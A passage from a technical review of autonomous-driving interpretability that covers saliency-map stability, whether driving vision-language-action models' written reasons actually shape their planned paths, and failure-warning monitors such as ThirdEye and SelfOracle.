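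The group trained the model in clear midday weather in CARLA and tested it in five other conditions. It drove an average distance of 352 without a collision, compared with 208 for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came at sunset, when it covered between 242 and 271 in three kinds of weather and no earlier method exceeded 125. In hard rain at noon, the difference was well within the spread of the results. The main paper evaluates the saliency maps on simulated control tasks with distracting backgrounds, not on driving. In these tasks, which include making a figure walk, the maps located the relevant regions more accurately than those of earlier methods, but the scores don't directly measure how much each map changed.

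Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention*, trained a parking model's attention map to match how strongly each part of the scene affects the controls. This targets faithfulness more directly than a stability penalty does. In closed-loop CARLA tests, the model parked successfully in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 81.0% without this training. The evidence for steadier attention is a visual comparison of two consecutive frames, and the researchers didn't test changes in lighting or weather.

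In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) instead trained a model's internal feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. The model's closed-loop driving score in CARLA rose from 53.10 to 61.87. In one town, its saliency maps covered 60% of the area of labelled pedestrians, up from 7%, but labelled objects of any kind still made up only about 2% of the area the maps highlighted. They didn't test whether the maps stayed the same when the images were disturbed.

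*Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (Peng, 2025) adds concept layers to an existing driving model and reports similar or better accuracy, but doesn't mention explanation stability. The DRIVE study measured the stability of a driving model's explanations but not closed-loop driving, while Sun's group did the reverse. Computing saliency maps on clean and altered images during Sun's CARLA drives would give both measurements for the same model.

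## Testing the written reasoning of language-based driving models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs a path and an explanation in ordinary words, for example that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. This explanation takes less skill to interpret than concept scores or saliency maps. Testers can disturb the camera images and see whether the explanation and the path change. They can also rewrite the explanation and see whether the path follows it, which directly tests faithfulness.

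### From images to a reason and a path

Much of the evidence concerns Alpamayo-R1, a VLA that Nvidia described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the latest camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and adds the car's recent motion.
2. A language model writes the reason one token at a time. Each token depends on the images, the motion and the words so far.
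3. A smaller network, the path decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second.
4. Equations of motion turn these pairs into 64 positions, or waypoints, for the next 6.4 seconds.

The reason comes before the path, so it can influence the path. But the decoder also has access to the images and the motion history. Write o for these inputs, z for the reason and a for the path. The model's probabilities are then

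p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o).

The last factor contains o as well as z. In training, a sensible reason nearly always comes with a sensible path, and the decoder can often work out the path from o alone. A model could therefore learn to drive well while making little use of z. Its sentences would still sound right, because the language model learned them from the same scenes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other VLAs in which the text and the path come from shared visual features and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

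*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by intervention. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning, a faithful model's path must turn right. The paper's strictest version lets the images affect the path only through the text. This is too strict for a one-sentence reason, which can't specify every car's position or how hard to brake. A fairer requirement is that changing the stated decision changes the path to match.

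Nvidia trained for a weaker property, agreement between the written reason and the path. Software converted each path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and checked them against the written reason. In a small version of Alpamayo-R1, the agreement score was 0.62 after ordinary training. Rewarding only the quality of the reasons improved them but lowered the score to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85.

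Agreement between the written reasoning and the planned path doesn't prove that the path depends on the reasoning, though, because the model could produce both from the same view of the road. Foutter's group compared 200 responses from Alpamayo models before and after this kind of reward-based training. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Training a model to write out its reasoning may still improve its driving. In 75 difficult closed-loop scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for a version trained to output only paths. The extra training could have improved features that the model uses for both reasoning and path planning, so this result doesn't show that the written reasoning influences the path.

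### Alpamayo-R1 under noise, fog and poor light

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested a 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving sequences. They compared the written reasoning and path the model produced under each of eight disturbances with those it produced on clean images. The noise levels below are standard deviations, evidently on the 0–255 scale. Path error is the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's.

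| Disturbance | Mean path error | Reasons changed | Path shift above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
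| Noise, 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The main result pools all 15,968 comparisons. In the 5,443 cases where the reason changed, the path shifted by an average of 21.8 m (median 15.4 m). In the 10,525 where it stayed the same, the average shift was 4.1 m (median 2.2 m).

These metres need care. According to the formula, the shift is the norm of the difference between two whole paths:

shift = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²),

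where d₁ is the distance between the two first waypoints, and so on. If every waypoint moved by the same distance d, the shift would be √64 × d, or 8d. A shift of 21.8 m therefore equals about 2.7 m per waypoint (root mean square), and 4.1 m equals about 0.5 m.

The other results show that 21.8 m cannot be an average per waypoint. The mean shift over all comparisons was 10.2 m, and the clean paths were on average 2.0 m from the human driver's route. If the shifts were averages per waypoint, the disturbed paths would have had a mean error of at least 8 m, but their mean error never exceeded 2.3 m.

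The 5 m threshold is also smaller than it sounds, since it averages only 0.6 m per waypoint. If the two paths drift apart steadily, they end about 1.1 m apart, and the difference may lie along the road, as when a car brakes slightly later. Priyadershi and Frtunikj nevertheless treat larger shifts as unsafe and describe them as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed.

Dimming the images changed 39% of the reasons and moved more than half of the paths by over 5 m. Yet the mean error rose by only 0.05 m, which could be chance. It probably stayed low because some paths moved away from the human driver's route while others moved towards it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a problem can show up in the reasoning before the path visibly suffers, but here the paths had moved too. Even in dim light, the paths shifted about four times as far when the reason changed as when it didn't.

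### Using a changed reason as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated any change in the reason as an alarm for a shift above 5 m. Precision is the share of correct alarms, and recall is the share of large shifts that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of smaller shifts that also set it off. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of unchanged reasons that came with a large shift.

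| Disturbance | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Large shifts among unchanged reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 10 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Light fog | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Heavy fog | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Noise, 30 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 30% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 31% |
| Noise, 50 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 42% |
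| Noise, 70 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 55% |
| All | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 23% |

When the written reason changes, the path has usually shifted substantially too, but an unchanged reason becomes weaker evidence of a stable path as the noise gets stronger. Only one unchanged reason in 20 came with a large path shift under the lightest noise, but more than half did under the heaviest. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that the language model falls back on common phrases when the image contains little information, while the path decoder has no such fallback.

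The alarm also has to compare each image with a clean copy, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj present the alarm as an evaluation method and don't claim it would work on the road.

### What the link does and doesn't show

Exact matching counted a reason as changed if any word differed, so harmless rewording could have blurred the result. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that 98.9% of the changed reasons differed in at least one action word or object reference. That doesn't fully rule out harmless rewording, since replacing "lead vehicle" with "car ahead" also changes an object reference. More convincingly, a graded measure of similarity in meaning correlated with the path shifts about as strongly (−0.54) as exact matching did (0.53). Exact matching therefore doesn't seem to have produced the link between changed reasons and path shifts.

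Some of the changes clearly matter. In one example, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention", which the disturbed model wrote without hedging.

The paper's most striking figure, a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the text and changes in the path, is weaker evidence than the individual comparisons. It uses only eight points, one for each disturbance, and stronger disturbances naturally change both more. Within a single disturbance, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.64. That link is real, but a shared cause could explain it. If fog hides the car ahead, the language model may stop mentioning the car and the path decoder may stop slowing for it, without either affecting the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational rather than causal.

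Random numbers are another possible shared cause of changes in the wording and the path. The model chooses its words partly at random, and the decoder starts each path from random numbers. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run, so identical inputs give identical outputs. But if both steps draw on the same sequence of numbers, a longer sentence uses more of them, so the decoder starts the path from different ones. The path could then change even if the decoder did not use the words. Running the clean images with two different seeds would show how large this effect is.

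All these tests were open-loop, so they can't show whether the car would have recovered from a shifted path or crashed. Both authors work for Nvidia, which developed the model. Their results don't make it look especially good, but a replication by another group would be valuable, particularly for the alarm.

### Suppressing the reason

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also limited the model's text to a single token, which left it almost no room to write a reason. Mean path error rose from 2.01 m to 2.31 m on clean images, and it also rose under all eight disturbances. Compared with the single token, the full reason reduced the error by 11.8% on average. The reduction was largest for lane changes, at 0.91 m.

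This was an intervention, so it is better evidence of causation than the correlation. It shows that producing text affects the path, but not that the text's meaning matters. The model had learned to plan after a full sentence, so cutting the sentence off gave the decoder unfamiliar input. A full sentence also gives the network more computation before it plans. A later study used a fairer control, replacing the reason with the same number of meaningless tokens.

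### Misleading the model through its text inputs

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained their own driving models so they could control what each one received. Their dataset has about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each scene has camera images and a text input with the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training examples, using the recorded positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver took.

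The table shows versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The scores, out of 100, are for three-second plans. In the closed-loop test, other traffic did not react to the car.

| Images | Text inputs | Writes reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Yes | All | No | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
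| No | All | No | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Yes | No past positions | Yes | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Yes | None | Yes | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning barely changed the scores, even when the images were removed too. The score of 92.54 without images reflects the test as much as the model, because most of the scenes evidently didn't require vision. The models had learned the same shortcut as imitation learners that copy their previous action, but through text.

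Song's group then took the trained model that used every input, replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it go on to generate the path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. If the model had regularly followed the false decisions, its scores should have fallen much further. Substituting images of a contradictory scene had just as little effect.

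Changing the text inputs had a large effect. In 300 scenes, the researchers added a false sideways speed equal to a fraction δ of the car's forward speed. They tested a version of the model that had received further training by reinforcement learning, and measured how far the end of the path moved. They divided this by the distance the false drift would carry the car:

ratio = endpoint shift / (δ × speed × time).

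At 10 m/s with δ = 0.1, the false sideways drift is 1 m/s, or 3 m over three seconds. A ratio of 1 means the endpoint moved exactly that far.

| δ | Mean endpoint shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

The path moved about twice as far as the false drift would explain, although the images showed nothing unusual. Some change in the path is reasonable, because a car that really is sliding sideways needs a different plan and the model can't identify which of its inputs is false.

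In the clearest test, the researchers mirrored the car's past positions, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. The planned direction reversed, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still matched the scene and supported the original direction. The text input must therefore have influenced the path without going through the written reasoning.

Song's group also measured attention weights. While producing the path, the model's final layer gave 27% of its attention to the text inputs, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. This fits their conclusion, but earlier layers gave more attention to the reasoning than to the text inputs. The interventions are much stronger evidence, because attention weights are a poor guide to what a network uses.

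### Rewriting the reason and leaving the scene alone

Song's models depended on a text summary of the car's motion, so the results may not apply to VLAs with other designs. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four released models (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5) without retraining them. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited text and the same images.

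Any edit can disturb a language model, even one that keeps the meaning. The group therefore paraphrased each reason as a control and subtracted its effect:

effect of edit = path change after edit − path change after paraphrase.

The table gives this effect in metres, as the average distance between waypoints. "Filler" replaces the reason with meaningless tokens of the same length. "Borrowed" inserts a decision from another scene, "negated" uses a fixed template to deny the decision, and "rewritten" has a language model change it, for example from nudging left to nudging right. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. ORION and the first AutoVLA row use 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and the other rows use 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV.

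| Model | Deleted | Filler | Borrowed | Negated | Rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

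Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. For ORION, the rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. For Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reason has little effect, but contradicting it moves the path by about half a metre or more. This suggests that the images already contain what the model's own reason would add, so the text affects the path only when it conflicts with them.

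Alpamayo-R1 falls in between, reacting to rewritten decisions but much less to negated or borrowed ones. Filler text affected it far less than deletion did, so some of the harm from cutting off the reason in the *Lost in Fog* suppression test may have come from the missing tokens rather than the missing meaning. The comparison isn't exact, because Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved, not whether it got worse.

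According to Manalu's group, the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. That extra training may explain why the newer model responds more consistently to meaning, although the two models could differ in other ways.

The group describes the link between reasoning and path as weak because changing the reasoning's meaning had at most 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is too strict for some edits. A car that follows an edit to nudge right instead of left may move its path by only a metre or two, far less than it would with the cameras blanked. Other edits, such as replacing "stop" with "keep going", should move the path by tens of metres if the car fully follows them. Comparing each edited path with one that carries out the new decision would be more informative.

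### Stated direction and actual direction

Manalu's group also checked unedited outputs. When the reason stated a move to the left or right, did the path end on that side?

| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test suits some manoeuvres better than others. AutoVLA's leftward and rightward paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions. Alpamayo's reasons often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, followed by a return to the middle of the lane. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, the road moves 3.6 m sideways over 60 m, which is enough to hide a nudge. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane would be a fairer test.

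AutoVLA's results show that a model's path can agree with its written reasoning while depending little on it. The path nearly always went in the direction described in the text, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. The model also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could determine both the text and the path.

In a further experiment, the researchers used image-editing software to remove the object cited in each reason, then had the model generate a new reason and path. They prepared 425 such cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new reasons consistently left out the removed object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the scene. The paths did not always change with them. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its reason from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed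 almost the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no overall rate.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with accuracy in predicting paths, though a sample this small could reveal only a strong correlation.

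### Good answers without images

A model's stated reason can also stay the same when the image changes because it never depended on the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests vision-language models on questions about traffic scenes. The study gave 12 models clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, and completely black images. Another language model graded the answers.

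When given black images instead of camera images, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions about what other road users would do and how the car should respond. It also answered 59.5% of multiple-choice questions about moving objects correctly, compared with 59.0% with the camera images. Models could guess answers from the question, which often named the camera and gave the object's position in the image. They could also give advice that suits nearly any road, such as keeping a safe distance.

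Not every model did this. Without images, the larger Qwen2-VL model's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the same multiple-choice questions, below the 33% expected from guessing. On questions about the car's own future behaviour, several models were close to chance even with clean images, so a small drop there does not measure their robustness.

The models had some ability to detect bad input, but they rarely mentioned a corrupted image unless the question named the problem. When it did, many became less accurate, partly because they replied that the image was too poor to answer from.

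Most of these were general-purpose models answering questions, and none of the scores measured a driven path. DriveBench therefore can't show how often a VLA like Alpamayo-R1 writes its reasons without using the image, but it shows that a model can give a fluent, sensible and completely stable explanation with no view of the road. That would explain why some of the reasons in *Lost in Fog* didn't change under heavy noise.

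### How both results can be true

*Lost in Fog* found that reason and path tend to change together, while the editing studies found that changing the reason often does little to the path. These findings are compatible. Suppose noise makes a model fail to detect the car ahead in a third of scenes, and in those scenes its text stops mentioning the car and its planned path becomes faster. In the other scenes, neither changes. Changes in text and path are then perfectly correlated, even if the decoder doesn't use the text. If it doesn't, editing the text while the car is still detected would not change the path.

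The real Alpamayo-R1 is less extreme, because rewriting its decision did move the path. In *Lost in Fog*, the model's path shifted about 2.2 m more per waypoint (root mean square), or perhaps 1.9 m as a plain average, when its stated reasons changed than when they didn't. Manalu's rewritten decisions moved the same model's path 0.48 m more than a paraphrase did, so the text could explain about a quarter of that difference. The two studies used different scenes and edits, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the disturbed image was the main cause of the shifted paths.

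This difference affects how engineers can use the text. An alarm can work from the correlation alone, just as a driver can rely on the brake lights of the car ahead. An investigator who reads the stated reason after a crash needs the causal link, because a sentence can describe the scene correctly without explaining why the car moved as it did.

One experiment could measure robustness and interpretability together. A tester would save the reasons that Alpamayo-R1 writes for a clean image and a noisy one, then run the model on all four combinations of image and reason, using the same random numbers each time. If the clean image with the noisy image's reason still gave the original path, that would show that the change in the reason did not cause the path to change under noise.

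## Using explanations to warn of driving failures

If unstable explanations tend to come before bad driving, a car could use them as an alarm. The tests of Alpamayo-R1's written reasons had a clean copy of each image for comparison, but a monitor in a moving car does not. It needs another standard, such as the explanations the model produced during normal driving.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) trains a second network to predict a steering model's error from its saliency maps. This network needs examples of errors to learn from, whereas the monitor in *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) can learn from normal driving alone.

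### From a saliency map to an alarm

ThirdEye monitors DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. It draws its maps with SmoothGrad, which makes 20 noisy copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages them. It then reduces each map to one number in one of three ways:

- The average score is the map's mean brightness.
- The change score is the mean difference between the map and the one for the previous frame.
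- The reconstruction score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains on maps from normal driving, so a large error suggests an unusual map.

The change score is the closest to explanation stability, although it compares consecutive frames and not a clean and a disturbed version of the same frame. It also has an odd formula:

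change = (1/N) Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁),

where the sum covers all N values in the map. Increases and decreases cancel out. If a map goes from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0), the score is 0, even though the highlighted area has moved to the other side of the image. As written, the formula detects changes in total brightness and misses changes in position. The paper describes its scores as strictly positive, so the software may use absolute values, which would give a score of 1.

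To set the threshold, the monitor groups the scores from normal driving into short windows and keeps the highest score in each. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these values. The threshold is then

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(x) is the fitted share of values below x and ε is the acceptable rate of false alarms. ThirdEye uses 5%.

This procedure comes from SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that Stocco, Weiss and colleagues describe in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). SelfOracle's autoencoder reconstructs the camera image itself, so the monitor needs no access to the driving network. In one example, the average reconstruction error was about 0.038, and the fitted curve put the threshold at 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and at 0.065 for a 1% rate.

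### Results in the simulator

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity simulator, where the car drove around a track at 30 mph. They recorded 349 failures, in which the car left the road, over 21 laps in extreme weather or darkness, 30 laps in milder weather and 20 sunny laps with faulty versions of DAVE-2. Software created the faulty versions by introducing typical development mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data.

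The researchers checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. They combined precision P and recall R into a score that gives recall more weight:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R).

The table shows averages over the three warning times, in per cent, for ThirdEye's change score and for SelfOracle.

| Source of failures | ThirdEye precision | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye F₃ | SelfOracle precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle F₃ |
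|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 30 | 100 | 80 | 23 | 87 | 33 |
| Milder weather | 34 | 96 | 80 | 23 | 98 | 69 |
| Faulty models | 69 | 100 | 96 | 48 | 74 | 69 |
| All | 44 | 99 | 85 | 31 | 86 | 57 |

ThirdEye's recall was still 98% three seconds before a failure. SelfOracle's score of 33 in extreme conditions doesn't match the precision and recall reported with it, which give about 68. Correcting this would raise SelfOracle's overall score from 57 to about 69. ThirdEye would still lead, but by much less than the 49% the paper reports.

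The way the researchers counted false alarms is a bigger problem. The paper defines false alarms as coming only from normal laps, which an unmodified DAVE-2 drove in sunshine. (Elsewhere, the paper contradicts this by describing precision as measured in anomalous conditions.) If the definition is right, a monitor that sounded continuously in rain would predict every rain failure and have no false alarms counted against it. Likewise, a monitor could predict every failure of a faulty model just by detecting that the model's maps differ from those of the unmodified one.

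ThirdEye may have done something similar. Its recall hardly changed between one and three seconds before a failure, which the researchers attribute to the faulty models always being fairly uncertain. An engineer could use such an alarm to recognize that a model needs more training, but it would be less useful for deciding when to brake.

The SelfOracle study counted false alarms in unfamiliar conditions. Its best-known version caught 405 of 526 failures (77%) but also raised 1,027 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms were correct. The false-alarm rate was 4.6% in normal conditions, close to the intended 5%, but 11.9% in unfamiliar ones. The alarm threshold therefore controls false alarms only in conditions like those used to set it. Lowering the intended rate to 1% reduced the share of failures caught to 56%.

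### A later comparison

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) studied the same three sets of failures again in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. Tonella and Stocco had worked on both earlier monitors. The ThirdEye study had treated 15 frames as one second, although different machines had recorded the laps at different frame rates. The new study used each lap's actual rate.

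It also tested two monitors based on the model's uncertainty. A deep ensemble is several copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random start. The more their steering angles differ, the higher the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of angles from one network by running it many times with random units switched off.

| Monitor | F₃, extreme conditions | F₃, milder weather | F₃, faulty models | F₃, all | Time per image |
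|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 105 times that of deep ensembles |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 12.8 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 17.7 ms |

SelfOracle now scored higher than ThirdEye overall, and ThirdEye kept its lead only on the faulty models. The results changed partly because Grewal and colleagues gave each monitor the threshold that worked best on these failures, which for SelfOracle was 1% instead of 5%. A carmaker couldn't choose a threshold this way, because it wouldn't know the failures in advance.

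The ensembles lead by a wide margin, but they were not driving the car. The researchers had to retrain DAVE-2 to build them, then used them to score existing recordings of another network's driving. When that network was faulty, the fault-free ensemble may have responded to camera views of a car drifting off course rather than to the fault itself. This could still make a good alarm, but it doesn't measure the driving model's own uncertainty.

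Computing time is another obstacle for ThirdEye. If the factor of 105 refers to the smallest ensemble, each map took about a quarter of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 3.5 metres. The simulator produced a new frame roughly every tenth of a second. These timings come from an ordinary processor. A graphics chip should be faster, but SmoothGrad still needs 20 passes through the network per image. VisualBackProp is fast enough, but it leaves out the layers that compute the steering.

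### When failures are rare

All these tests contained far more failures than ordinary driving does. Take a hypothetical car for which 1 in 1,000 driving windows precedes a failure. Its alarm catches 90% of those windows and fires falsely on 5% of the rest. In a million windows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure follows | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No failure follows | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
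| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms are right, or about 1.8%. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. If each window lasts one second, the car in this example fails about every 17 minutes. A safer car would have fewer failures to catch but almost as many false alarms, so an even smaller share of its alarms would be right.

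The chance of a failure rises from 0.1% to 1.8% when the alarm sounds, but it sounds about every 20 seconds. Braking hard each time would endanger the traffic behind, and a driver who had to take over each time would soon stop paying attention. A mild response makes more sense, such as slowing slightly, leaving a larger gap or saving the recording for engineers. Hard braking needs a much lower false-alarm rate or a second sign of danger, such as an obstacle in the planned path.

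The warning time also limits which responses are possible. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 30 mph in about two seconds, so a three-second warning is enough. From 70 mph it needs about four and a half seconds. A handover is even harder, because the driver has to look up and understand the situation before acting. ThirdEye's alarms never triggered braking or a handover, so its results don't show how many failures a response would have prevented.

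### Monitors for newer planners

No study appears to have repeated ThirdEye's test on a newer planner, but two have tested other monitors. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor called RiskMonitor on plans that would or wouldn't lead to a collision. Its better version uses the planner's internal features and the predicted paths of other road users relative to the planned path.

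RiskMonitor's results with UniAD as the planner show how the base rate affects the share of alarms that are correct. On recorded drives, about 8% of the plans came too close to another road user. At the threshold that caught half of these, 63% of the alarms were correct. In a closed-loop simulator that stages dangerous situations, about half of the samples were positive, and 95% of the alarms were correct at the same recall. These figures imply almost the same false-alarm rate in both tests, 2.6% and 2.7%. If recall and the 2.7% false-alarm rate stayed the same but only 1 in 1,000 samples was positive, 1.8% of the alarms would be correct.

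Xiong and colleagues also used the alarm to stop the car when the predicted risk was high, which cut UniAD's collision rate in the simulator from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is much stronger evidence that the alarm is useful than a prediction score would be. But the car has a good reason to stop in nearly every staged scenario, so the result doesn't measure the harm needless braking would do in ordinary traffic.

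Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a monitor needs access to the planner's internal features. They used the planner VAD on recorded drives and counted its path as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's or caused a new collision. The scores below give the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

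| Information the monitor uses | Score |
|---|---|
| How unusual the front-camera features are | 0.500 |
| How unusual the overhead-view features are | 0.526 |
| Planning features, trained on failures | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, driving command and planned path, trained on failures | 0.900 |
| All the inputs of the previous two rows | 0.890 |

The first two rows use the same idea as SelfOracle and ThirdEye, that unusual inputs or internal states precede failures, but it was useless for predicting failures here. One likely reason is that most of these failures happened in ordinary-looking scenes, while the Udacity tests used snow, darkness and broken models. The planning features predicted failures, but adding them to the car's motion and planned path did not improve the predictions. The result was similar when failure meant touching the edge of the road, which the monitor couldn't determine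 from the planned path alone.

### When explanation and driving come apart

An alarm based on explanations misses a failure when the model makes a mistake but its explanation looks the same as usual. The alarm's threshold comes from the model's own normal driving, so any fault in that driving counts as normal. In tests by Kenny and colleagues, a car stopped at the same place each time for a nonexistent vehicle, with almost the same concept scores. A monitor trained on those runs would not have raised an alarm. It would also miss a failure in which the explanation map still highlighted a pedestrian but the braking became too weak.

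To reduce such misses, *EvoEye* (2026) searches for driving scenarios that the current monitor handles badly and uses them to update it. It also combines internal signals from several modules of a driving system.

False alarms arise when the explanation changes for a harmless reason. A saliency map should change when the car enters a tunnel or a sharp bend, even though the car may handle both well. Ghorbani and colleagues found that slight noise can also change gradient maps without changing the output, although SmoothGrad's averaging should reduce this.

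### Predicting a failure without explaining it

A saliency map, like a written reason, can help warn of driving failures without being faithful. Snow changes the camera image, so it changes almost any map computed from that image, including the output of an edge detector. If the car also tends to crash in snow, the changed map predicts crashes whether or not it marks what the network used. The maps don't have to be readable either. Porres and colleagues couldn't interpret the maps of a model that drove perfectly, but a monitor could still learn what those maps normally look like.

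*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) includes driving scenes where the attention map misses the cause of the car's behaviour. If such maps regularly appeared before failures, they would still be a good warning.

SelfOracle serves as a partial control because it uses the image without the driving network. In the 2024 comparison, it did better than ThirdEye in bad weather and worse on the faulty models. The result on the faulty models suggests that ThirdEye's maps contain some information about the network that the image lacks, but a masking test like Kim and Canny's would be needed to show that the maps mark the right pixels.

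The method of Advani and colleagues would show whether explanations improve a driving-failure alarm. A tester would add a score for explanation stability to a monitor that uses the car's motion and planned path, then check whether the monitor catches more failures at the same false-alarm rate.
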